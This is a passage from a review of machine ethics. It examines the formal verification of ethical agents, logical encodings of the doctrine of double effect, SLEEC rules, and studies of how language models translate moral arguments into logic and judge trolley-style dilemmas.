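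A's rule considers only consequences. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* gives the practical reason that a simulation can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. Double effect would have caused trouble here. If a programmer entered the dangers in the table into HERA as negative utilities, and the human's safety as a positive one, the collision would be a harm that brings about the human's rescue. HERA's means condition would forbid the rescue, even though the collision saves the same person it harms.

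### What the proofs cover

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the experiment as a program on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the central square. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of the two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They then used a model checker to explore every possible run of the program.

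The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human. The researchers therefore proved the weaker property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in. One human never fell in, but the other did with a probability of about 72%, because the robot always moved first to a far corner, on the wrong side of the hole.

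These proofs could not have revealed the dithering, which was the real robot's main fault. The simplification that made the proofs possible let the robot reach any square in a single step, so it lost no time by changing direction.

A more general result covers the consequence engine on its own, choosing among four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes. The model checker went through all 65,536 combinations and proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. This holds in any surroundings, but it covers only predictions, so if the simulator wrongly predicts that H will swerve, the engine can satisfy the theorem while H falls in. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it may move the robot into a position where every further action is bad.

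### An aircraft with a ranking of harms

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier agent that controls an uncrewed aircraft and chooses between whole plans. The agent follows the normal rules of aviation until it has no plan left or its plan fails. It then gets new plans from a separate planner, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate, and compares them by the most serious of these concerns. If two plans tie, the agent prefers the one with fewer violations at that level. If they are still tied, it compares them at the next level down.

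In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. The numbers give the seriousness of each violation:

| Route | What it risks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to the aircraft itself (1), hitting the runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to the aircraft itself (1), hitting a member of staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | Hitting a crewed aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. The proofs cover a different scenario, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head on and may keep matching the agent's evasive turns. The model checker explored every order in which the agent's plans could succeed or fail. It proved that the agent chooses a plan that violates a concern only when every plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious.

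The proved properties do not quite guarantee that the agent picks the least bad plan. Suppose the agent has already tried turning left without success. Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft. An emergency landing carries the same risk, and also risks hitting something on the ground and breaking a rule about altitude. An agent that chose the emergency landing would still satisfy every proved property, because returning to base violates an equally serious concern. The actual agent returned to base, and Dennis and colleagues note that proving further properties of the same kind could establish that it always makes the best choice.

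The proofs also rest on several assumptions:

- The agent's ordinary plans are ethical.
- The planner labels each new plan with the right concerns. In the prototype there was no general planner, and the researchers wrote the plans for each scenario by hand.
- The designers know every context the aircraft can be in, such as cruising or landing, and it is in only one at a time.
- Somebody has already ranked the concerns correctly.

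The published code for the brake failure shows why the last assumption matters. It lists the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damaging the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting a crewed aircraft. Under the paper's definition, an agent with these numbers would continue straight into the crewed aircraft, and one could still prove that it followed its ranking. The reversal is probably a mistake in the printed listing, since the text gives the opposite order and reports that the agent turned left.

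*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), a later version of the work, describes the result as showing that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the agent's sensors miss the staff member beside the runway, it may drive into that person without violating the theorem.

The ranking records only whether a plan risks violating a concern, so a remote risk of hitting someone counts as much as a near certainty. It also ignores the difference between a means and a side effect. Its advantage over double effect is that it always ranks at least one plan first. The program of Berreby and colleagues returns no answer if both trolley options are forbidden, so it would be little help in choosing a plan for an aircraft without brakes.

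### A robot that explains its verdicts

Lindner and colleagues built their robot IMMANUEL to discuss dilemmas with people. HERA's model checker takes a causal model and a principle, and returns a verdict and the conditions that the action meets or violates. The robot combines this result with stored sentence patterns and movements, so it can tell someone, for example, that double effect forbids a lie because lying would use a bad means.

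IMMANUEL's movements are meant to give the impression that the robot is thinking, but its explanation does correspond to the calculation, since it names the condition that failed. In experiments, some people found that talking to the robot made them more aware of their own moral views. However, programmers had built its causal models by hand. If someone thinks that Mr. Smith's false belief does him no harm, IMMANUEL can explain what follows from counting it as a harm, but not why it should count as one.

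### The gray-box requirement

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted their encoding of double effect to work as a separate layer that could also check systems not built in logic, such as neural networks. They distinguish such systems by how much they reveal. A black box takes in information and produces actions, and the layer cannot check it at all. One could train it to report its intentions in words, but the check would then depend on the honesty of its reports. A white box reveals everything it intends, believes and knows. Their minimum lies in between and is called the gray-box requirement. At any moment, an observer must be able to establish:

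1. what the system intends and does not intend;
2. which acts are forbidden to it.

Intentions are on the list because a system can value a result highly without intending it. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, someone who would value winning a million dollars but does nothing that could win the money does not intend to win it. They calculate intentions from utilities, probabilities and the available alternatives, so a designer may not need to list them by hand.

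Besides the two items on the list, the layer needs values for the proportionality condition and a causal model for the means condition before it can run a full check. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketched how two common kinds of system might provide these values and the model.

The first sketch is for a planner in the style of STRIPS, a classic planning system. Such a planner represents a situation as a set of facts, and each action by the facts it requires, adds and deletes. The planner's goal serves as its intention, and a classification of its actions supplies the prohibitions. The test for means is the quick one that Lindner and colleagues criticised, in which a harm counts as a means if one action in the plan requires it and a later action produces the good effect. It also misses the standard case of a harmful means:

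```
push
  requires   man on bridge, trolley moving
  adds       man dead, trolley stopped
  deletes    man on bridge, trolley moving
```

No action requires the man to be dead, so his death counts as a side effect and the push passes the means condition. Splitting the push and the collision into two actions would not change this result, because the collision requires him to be on the track, not dead.

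The second sketch is for a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent of this kind cannot observe its situation directly, so it keeps a probability for every state it might be in and chooses actions that maximise its expected reward. This creates two problems for double effect. The agent's only aim is reward, and each state is an indivisible unit, so there are no separate good and bad effects to examine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest describing each state by several variables and adding up a value for each. A care robot's reward might then look like this:

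```
drip = running         +2
patient = in pain      −3
battery = low          −1
reward for this state  −2
```

The layer could now recognise the patient's pain as a bad effect. The sketch also includes goal states for the agent to reach while it collects reward, which would be treated as its intentions. This works only if the goals guide the agent's choices, not if designers label some states as goals after training it on reward. The sketch also has no test for whether a bad effect is a means to the good one.

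Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, later applied the same two requirements to people. They propose an AI that locks a gun when its owner is about to commit murder, which requires information about what the owner intends and what is forbidden. In one simulation, their theorem prover took less than a second to prove that an attacker's gun must lock. In another, it took three seconds to prove that the doctrine of double effect permits the police to shoot the attacker, so their guns must not lock.

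The simulations skip the most difficult step, working out what the attacker wants and intends, because the premises already include it. Timing is also a problem, since an officer under fire would have to wait three seconds if the gun stays locked until the AI finds a proof. The verdict on the police also depends on a peculiarity of the 2017 test for means. Deleting the attacker from the premises removes the threat as well as his death, so the people in danger survive and the test counts his death as a side effect. It would give the same answer even if the police could easily have disarmed him.

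### Strengths of belief

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admitted in 2017 that their formalisation had no way of handling uncertainty. *Strength Factors* was a first attempt to fill this gap. It borrows five levels of belief from Roderick Chisholm, who also devised the puzzle about Jones. Each level depends on which attitude is more reasonable for the agent:

| Level | Name | An agent holds φ at this level if... |
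|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | suspending judgement is not more reasonable than believing φ |
| 2 | Some presumption in favour | believing φ is more reasonable than believing its negation |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | believing φ is more reasonable than suspending judgement |
| 4 | Evident | φ is at level 3, and only certainties are more reasonable to believe |
| 5 | Certain | φ is at level 3, and nothing is more reasonable to believe |

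Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define it by probability when both statements have one. Otherwise, the more reasonable statement is the one with the simpler proof, for instance the shorter one. If the agent cannot prove both, it is the one requiring the smaller change to the agent's premises. They chose named levels partly because studies show that people have trouble understanding raw probabilities.

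A conclusion gets the same level of certainty as its weakest premise. This rule is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for how small doubts add up. Suppose a robot's conclusion depends on 20 independent premises, each 95% likely to be true and rated beyond reasonable doubt. The conclusion is then also rated beyond reasonable doubt, although the probability that all 20 premises are true is only 36%. Another rule gives everything the agent perceives the highest level, so a camera error enters the proof as a certainty.

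The system was a work in progress and covered only belief and perception. It had no operators for intention or obligation, so it could not yet express the conditions of double effect. Someone would also have to decide how strongly a robot must believe that a harm is not a means to the good effect before it may act.

### Rules written with doctors and lawyers

Another approach starts from a robot's daily work instead of a general moral principle. SLEEC rules take their name from the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. In 2022 Beverley Townsend and colleagues described how a team with expertise in fields such as ethics, law and medicine can turn a broad norm, such as respect for privacy, into rules for a particular robot. A well-known example is for a robot that helps people get dressed:

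```
when    the user asks for the curtains to be opened
then    open the curtains
unless  the user is undressed,
        in which case refuse and explain why
unless  the user is highly distressed,
        in which case open the curtains
```

Each "unless" overrides the lines above it, much as in a logic program with exceptions. The rule contains no terms for intentions, means or utilities, because the people who wrote it have already weighed privacy against distress. A doctor or lawyer can therefore read it and object to a particular line, which would be much harder with the modal formulas for double effect. But the rule does not help in situations that its writers did not foresee.

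Separate rules can also conflict. In 2024 Nick Feng and colleagues published a tool that translates such rules into logic and searches for conflicts, redundancies and gaps. Teams that included ethicists, lawyers and engineers used it in nine case studies to check 233 rules for systems such as care robots and drones, and found 62 problems. The tool checks only the rules, so these results do not show whether a robot can tell that somebody is highly distressed.

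A consistent set of rules can still be wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that collecting values from the people concerned does not guarantee that a machine's ethics are correct, and they call for a more systematic account of the properties such a system should have. In the curtain example, everybody in the room might approve the last exception without considering that it exposes an undressed patient to the street.

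### An argument among the builders

*A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) sets out where four researchers with different approaches agree and disagree. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu take the most confident position. Their method is to choose an ethical theory and a code, automate the reasoning with a theorem prover, build it into the robot's operating system, and install the result in the robot. They imagine a freight yard where a robot governed by double effect diverts a runaway train from five robots towards one. They believe that artificial moral agents of this kind already exist, and state this as a theorem.

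Vivek Nallur and Louise Dennis accept that the theorem follows from its definitions, one of which counts any artificial agent capable of the four steps as a moral agent. They doubt that the definitions capture what most people mean by "moral agent". Their doubt is reasonable, since the theorem settles how to use a phrase but gives little indication of how well such a robot would behave.

Nallur mainly objects to choosing a theory at the start, because several principles usually apply to a real problem and people move between them. He works on telepresence robots, which let relatives and carers see and talk to an elderly person from a distance. When the person goes into the bedroom, respecting their privacy may mean turning the camera off, while protecting their safety may mean leaving it on. Nallur would let the robot use the principle that the people affected prefer in that kind of case,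 but this does not resolve the conflict if the elderly person wants the camera off and their daughter wants it on. He also wants robots to be able to break a rule for someone's benefit, as people sometimes do. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu concede that the main ethical theories contradict one another and say they themselves have no solution ready to recommend.

Dennis focuses on the facts and values that engineers enter. In her example, a smart home that follows double effect should turn on the lights so people can escape at night. Lights use electricity, which the system may have listed as a harm, so the engineers must ensure the system treats the consumption as unintended or harmless. In HERA, calling it unintended might not be enough. If a programmer writes that the light depends on the electricity, as it does in reality, the consumption becomes a means to the escape, and HERA forbids switching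 on the lights through reasoning that is correct at every step.

All four agree that ethical reasoning good enough for many applications can be written in formal terms, and that most current machines whose decisions have ethical effects should use such reasoning. They also agree that these machines currently need testing, consultation with the people affected and monitoring after deployment, and that the designers remain morally responsible. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu hope for a future in which only formally verified systems may take ethically significant actions, but someone would still have to check that what the smart home's engineers had written about electricity was correct.

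## Language models as translators and as judges

The engineers of Dennis's smart home would have to write their facts about electricity by hand, as the builders of most encodings have done. A language model can now draft such facts from a description of a case in ordinary language. It can also judge directly, without the logic, whether an act is permissible.

### From a sentence to a proof

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system that combines a language model with a solver. Given a statement such as "I crushed the frog", the system has to identify which moral norm the act violates, for example care, fairness or authority. The language model, GPT-3.5, predicts a norm, writes an explanation and translates it into a logic program. The solver then works backwards from each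 possible violation. If it derives the norm that GPT-3.5 predicted, the explanation counts as valid. Otherwise GPT-3.5 adds missing premises, revises its prediction and tries again.

For the frog, the researchers supplied the first of these rules and the model supplied the others:

```
violates_care(X, Y)  if physical_harm(X), animal(Y)
animal(X)            if frog(X)
compression(X)       if crush(X)
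pushing_force(X)     if compression(X)
```

The solver has no rule for inferring physical harm from pushing force, so it compares the words and treats two terms as equivalent if people use them in similar enough ways. "Pushing force" and "physical harm" score 0.823, above the threshold of 0.5. The verdict on the frog is right, but the solver would reach the same verdict on someone who massaged a dog, by much the same proof, because a massage also involves compression.

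The results separate two things that are easy to confuse. In this table, the F1 score measures from 0 to 100 how well the system identified the norm that human annotators had chosen:

| | 166 easy statements | 145 hard statements |
|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations, first attempt | 40.4% | 31.7% |
| Valid explanations, after three corrections | 65.1% | 55.2% |
| F1 score, first attempt | 52.8 | 58.3 |
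| F1 score, after three corrections | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| F1 score, humans | 85.1 | 83.4 |

On the hard statements, the corrections made many more explanations valid but barely changed accuracy. An explanation counts as valid if the solver's result matches the model's, and the model may add premises until it does. People who examined a sample of the invalid explanations found that about 82% lacked a plausible premise and the rest contained no recognisable argument. Quan and his co-authors accept that the system cannot reason precisely about complex dilemmas.

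### Supplying the missing premise

A successor, *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026), uses richer logics. Farjami and colleagues wrote 103 short arguments, 47 of which follow patterns typical of bioethics, such as a conflict between two principles. GPT-4o or an early DeepSeek model translates each argument into one of four logics. The proof assistant Isabelle checks that the premises are consistent and tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

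GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, reaching a valid explanation in 77.67% of cases. First-order logic led to fewer syntax errors but also fewer finished proofs, although it worked best for commonsense arguments. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and a current one would probably make fewer syntax errors. What the model adds when a proof fails is a harder problem than syntax.

In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that one ought to treat. According to the explanation, the refusal is not autonomous, so the reason against treatment no longer applies and only the reason for it remains. Isabelle could not derive "you ought to treat" from "there is a reason to treat". GPT-4o filled this gap in standard deontic logic by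 adding the premise that you ought to give the treatment when the life-saving benefit is the main consideration and the opposing reason no longer applies.

That is sensible, but it is almost the same judgement the proof was supposed to justify. The procedure starts from a conclusion and looks for premises that yield it. A model asked to defend the opposite conclusion could add that doctors must honour a refusal until a court has ruled on the patient's competence, and Isabelle would accept that proof too. The success rate therefore measures how often a model can complete an argument. A doctor may still find the result useful, because the moral premise on which the conclusion depends is now written down and open to objection.

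### Reading the story correctly

A solver can also check that a supposed dilemma really is one. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a Google model extract dilemmas from four classic novels. The model wrote each situation as a premise P and two duties, D1 and D2, and a solver called Z3 tested three things:

```
P and D1        can be true together
P and D2        can be true together
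P, D1 and D2    cannot all be true
```

Of 185 candidates, 156 passed the test, which removes cases where the model's description allows the character to fulfil both duties. The test cannot detect a compromise that is missing from that description. If the novel offers a third option but the model writes that the hero must either confess or keep silent, Z3 will confirm that he has no other choice. The encoding also makes both duties absolute, so it cannot express that saving a life outweighs keeping a promise. The researchers suggest adding weights, but somebody would again have to set them.

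*CPUNeSy* (2026) describes a model-and-checker system tested on legal and medical problems. It warns that a model can misread a contract or a clinical note even when the later inference passes verification. For double effect, even a faithful translation can decide the verdict. A model might write in one run that the man's body stops the trolley and in another that his death does, and this difference is enough to reverse HERA's verdict on the push.

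### A translation by hand

People mistranslate too. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, used no language model. They added operators such as "always" and "eventually" to deontic logic, wrote five ethical requirements for each of two prediction systems, and tied every term by hand to a column of data. One system predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and the other decides on loans. Z3 then compared the requirements with recorded decisions. These are the loan requirements, with the formulas put back into English:

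| Intended requirement | What the formula says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every applicant gets a decision | If someone applies, it ought to be that the system approves the loan or does not | Satisfied |
| Applicants who meet the financial criteria get the loan | If credit score or income is above the threshold, the system approves the loan | Satisfied |
| Similar applicants get the same outcome | It ought to be that two applicants with similar scores and incomes are both approved or both not | Not satisfied |
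| Decisions do not depend on gender | It is not permitted that, if the applicant is a woman, the system approves the loan | Not satisfied |
| Rejected applicants can appeal | If the system does not approve a loan, the applicant may at some point appeal | Satisfied |

The formula in the top row is always true, so even a lender that ignored all its mail would satisfy it. The appeal requirement is almost as weak, because the program defines "may appeal" as "was rejected".

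The formula about gender is wrong because it forbids a classical conditional. Forbidding a conditional means requiring its first half to be true and its second half to be false, so the formula requires every applicant to be a woman whose loan is not approved, and a perfectly fair lender would violate it. Two of the three requirements that the system for predicting reoffending failed have the same form.

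The requirement about similar applicants is much better, and learning that it is not met is informative. But the requirement does not mention gender, so its failure alone does not establish the gender disparity that Priya and Rao report. They tested example datasets and recorded decisions, and make no claims about deployed systems.

Experts have made similar mistakes elsewhere, such as the extra negation sign in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's condition on forbidden acts. So a language model does not have to translate perfectly to be useful. It might already help by translating a finished formula back into plain English, where readers would easily notice a requirement that all applicants be women.

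### Formal Raising

A proposal from October 2026 would bring formal rules into a model's training. It builds on the idea of "model raising", that a model should acquire values together with its abilities instead of receiving them afterwards. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, want to state some of those values as properties that a machine can check. Most of the plan does not exist yet:

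| Built | Proposed |
|---|---|
| A short C program that ranks actions by ethical properties | A training process in which the results of such checks become examples and feedback |
| Yes-or-no properties, which a programmer sets for each action | Properties over time, such as authorisation before any dangerous action |
| A few worked examples | A language model that drafts properties from policy documents, for experts to approve |

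The program compares two actions at the highest priority on which they differ. Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. A true answer endangers life, which has priority 100, and a false one violates truthfulness, which has priority 50, so the program selects the lie. Nobody had to write an exception for this case. If two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that it cannot decide.

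In the switch case, it would do that if the programmer marked both options as endangering life and causing serious harm. One death sets the same yes-or-no values as five, so the number of deaths makes no difference. The program also has no property for using somebody as a means. A programmer could add one, but would have to decide case by case when it applies, as with the hand-written labels in Pereira and Saptawijaya's early programs.

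The published table makes non-discrimination a strict rule but not protection of life, so the program would choose an action that endangers a life over one that discriminates. Drechsler and Plump call the order illustrative and stress that any guarantee depends on a correct description of the situation. The program will approve a manipulative conversation if it is labelled as harmless.

*NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) is also only a proposal. It combines neural networks for perception with three logics, which cover duties, other agents' viewpoints and uncertain beliefs. Its example is an agent that divides water among two communities and a wildlife sanctuary during a drought. The logical layer is supposed to exclude actions that violate ethical principles, yet the agent in the example may override short-term obligations if this lowers a measure of overall uncertainty. It is unclear whether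 the ethical principles or the goal of reducing uncertainty takes priority when they conflict.

### Do models distinguish means from side effects?

Researchers have compared how models and people judge harm as a means and harm as a side effect since at least *MoCa* (2023), which included this distinction among several factors in moral dilemmas. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) described how to generate matched stories from causal diagrams, with the harm as a means in one version and a side effect in the other. GPT-4 could not reliably keep the two apart while writing the stories, which suggests it may be unreliable as a translator. The researchers therefore generated each structure separately and had people supervise that stage.

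Newer models usually give the familiar answers to the trolley cases. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven models would throw the switch and one declined to choose. Six would not push the man off the footbridge, Gemini would, and one declined to choose. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five leading models also disagreed about the footbridge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the push, saying that pushing would use the stranger as a mere means, and contrasted this with redirecting an existing threat.

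Few of the people in Hauser's study explained their judgments so well. But philosophers have discussed these cases for decades, and a model trained on their writings can repeat the standard explanation without being able to apply it to a new case. The two cases also differ in the muscle force involved.

Better experiments control for such things. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) put the switch case to models in six wordings and the footbridge case in four, 100 times each. In one wording, "yes" means leaving the lever alone, which exposes a model that just tends to say yes. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied three features independently: whether the harm is a means, whether the agent uses personal force, and whether the agent benefits. They presented the resulting eight versions of each dilemma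 to six models, as text and as pictures.

One of their experiments bears on proportionality because it varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. Llama 3.2 chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 at the worst ratio and 0.6 at the best when the dilemmas were given as text, but the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio when the same dilemmas were given as pictures. The larger of two Qwen models was more consistent, so newer systems may do better, but a robot that makes these judgments from camera images still needs to be tested on such images.

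A designer could also state the principle in the prompt and ask the model to follow it. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CORDA* with 90 dilemmas and ten fairly small models. Without instructions, nine of the ten put avoiding direct personal harm above reducing total harm. The researchers then gave the models explicit rankings, for instance that harm to humans matters more than harm to animals, which matters more than harm to robots. All the models responded to the rankings, but several followed them inconsistently.

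The result about the models' defaults needs some caution. The study counted refusals and unreadable answers as doing nothing, which in the footbridge case is the same as deciding not to push. Some of the models' apparent respect for the man on the bridge may therefore be reluctance to answer. "Direct physical harm" is also a different category from harm as a means, as the pole, trapdoor and switch versions of the footbridge case show.

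### Should logic check the verdict?

The case for a logical check is strongest where a model's verdicts change for bad reasons. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that inducing an emotion reversed up to 20% of verdicts across seven models, though more capable models were less susceptible. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that emotional material irrelevant to the decision can also shift a model's choices. The formulas for double effect give the same answer whatever the user's mood, but if the same model writes the premises, the mood could affect those instead.

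A check can also make a system look more reliable than it is. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model on their dilemmas by rewarding arguments that it judged to be good itself. These were the results on other moral tests:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options came in a different order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever told the story, from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
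| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent but did not become a better judge. The training used a solver only to select the dilemmas. However, a solver that checks a model's argument against the model's own premises has the same weakness, because it tests only whether the argument and premises are consistent with each other.

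In an independent check, people would write the principle and the values, and the model would extract the facts before anyone had proposed a verdict. One could then test the model on matched stories that differ only in whether the harm is a means, and count how often its formulas differ in the right place. The validity rates of Quan's and Farjami's systems do not measure this. A full double-effect check would also need the model's intentions, and under the gray-box requirement, the model's own report of them is not enough.

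### Do models capture the exceptions?

The opposite position is that a model trained on human judgement has absorbed exceptions that no programmer could list, such as Dancy's stolen library book. The most direct evidence comes from Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which added one of three kinds of context to dilemmas about breaking a moral rule: the benefits of breaking it, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship to the person affected. For example, someone who would not smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child.

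Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and so did the 132 people in a survey. This supports the position, because nobody had programmed the models to make these adjustments, and a logic program would have needed separate rules for them.

However, people responded most to relationships (12 points) and least to benefits (8 points), whereas most models responded most to benefits. Agreement on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to agreement on the exceptions. GPT-4o mini matched the human majority on 65% of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes, an older open model, on only 35%, but OpenHermes followed people's reactions to benefits and suffering more closely. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so the figures for single models are rough.

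Some of these shifts are also probably not exceptions worth capturing. Learning that a book was stolen changes the facts, whereas hearing about terrified screams mostly makes a known fact more vivid. Yet the screams moved people more than an explicit statement of the benefits did, and a model that copied human judgement perfectly would reproduce that effect. Its designers would also have to decide whose judgement to copy, because approval of the footbridge push ranges from 11% to 78% between samples.

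The more promising use of a model's sensitivity to context is to suggest exceptions before anyone deploys the robot. A model given a rule against causing pain would probably mention vaccination and dentistry, and the programmer could then add a condition about consent. Drechsler and Plump's plan for drafting properties leaves the final approval to human experts. Those experts would have to read the formulas as well as the English summaries, since the summary of the loan requirement on gender would not alert them to a problem in its formula.
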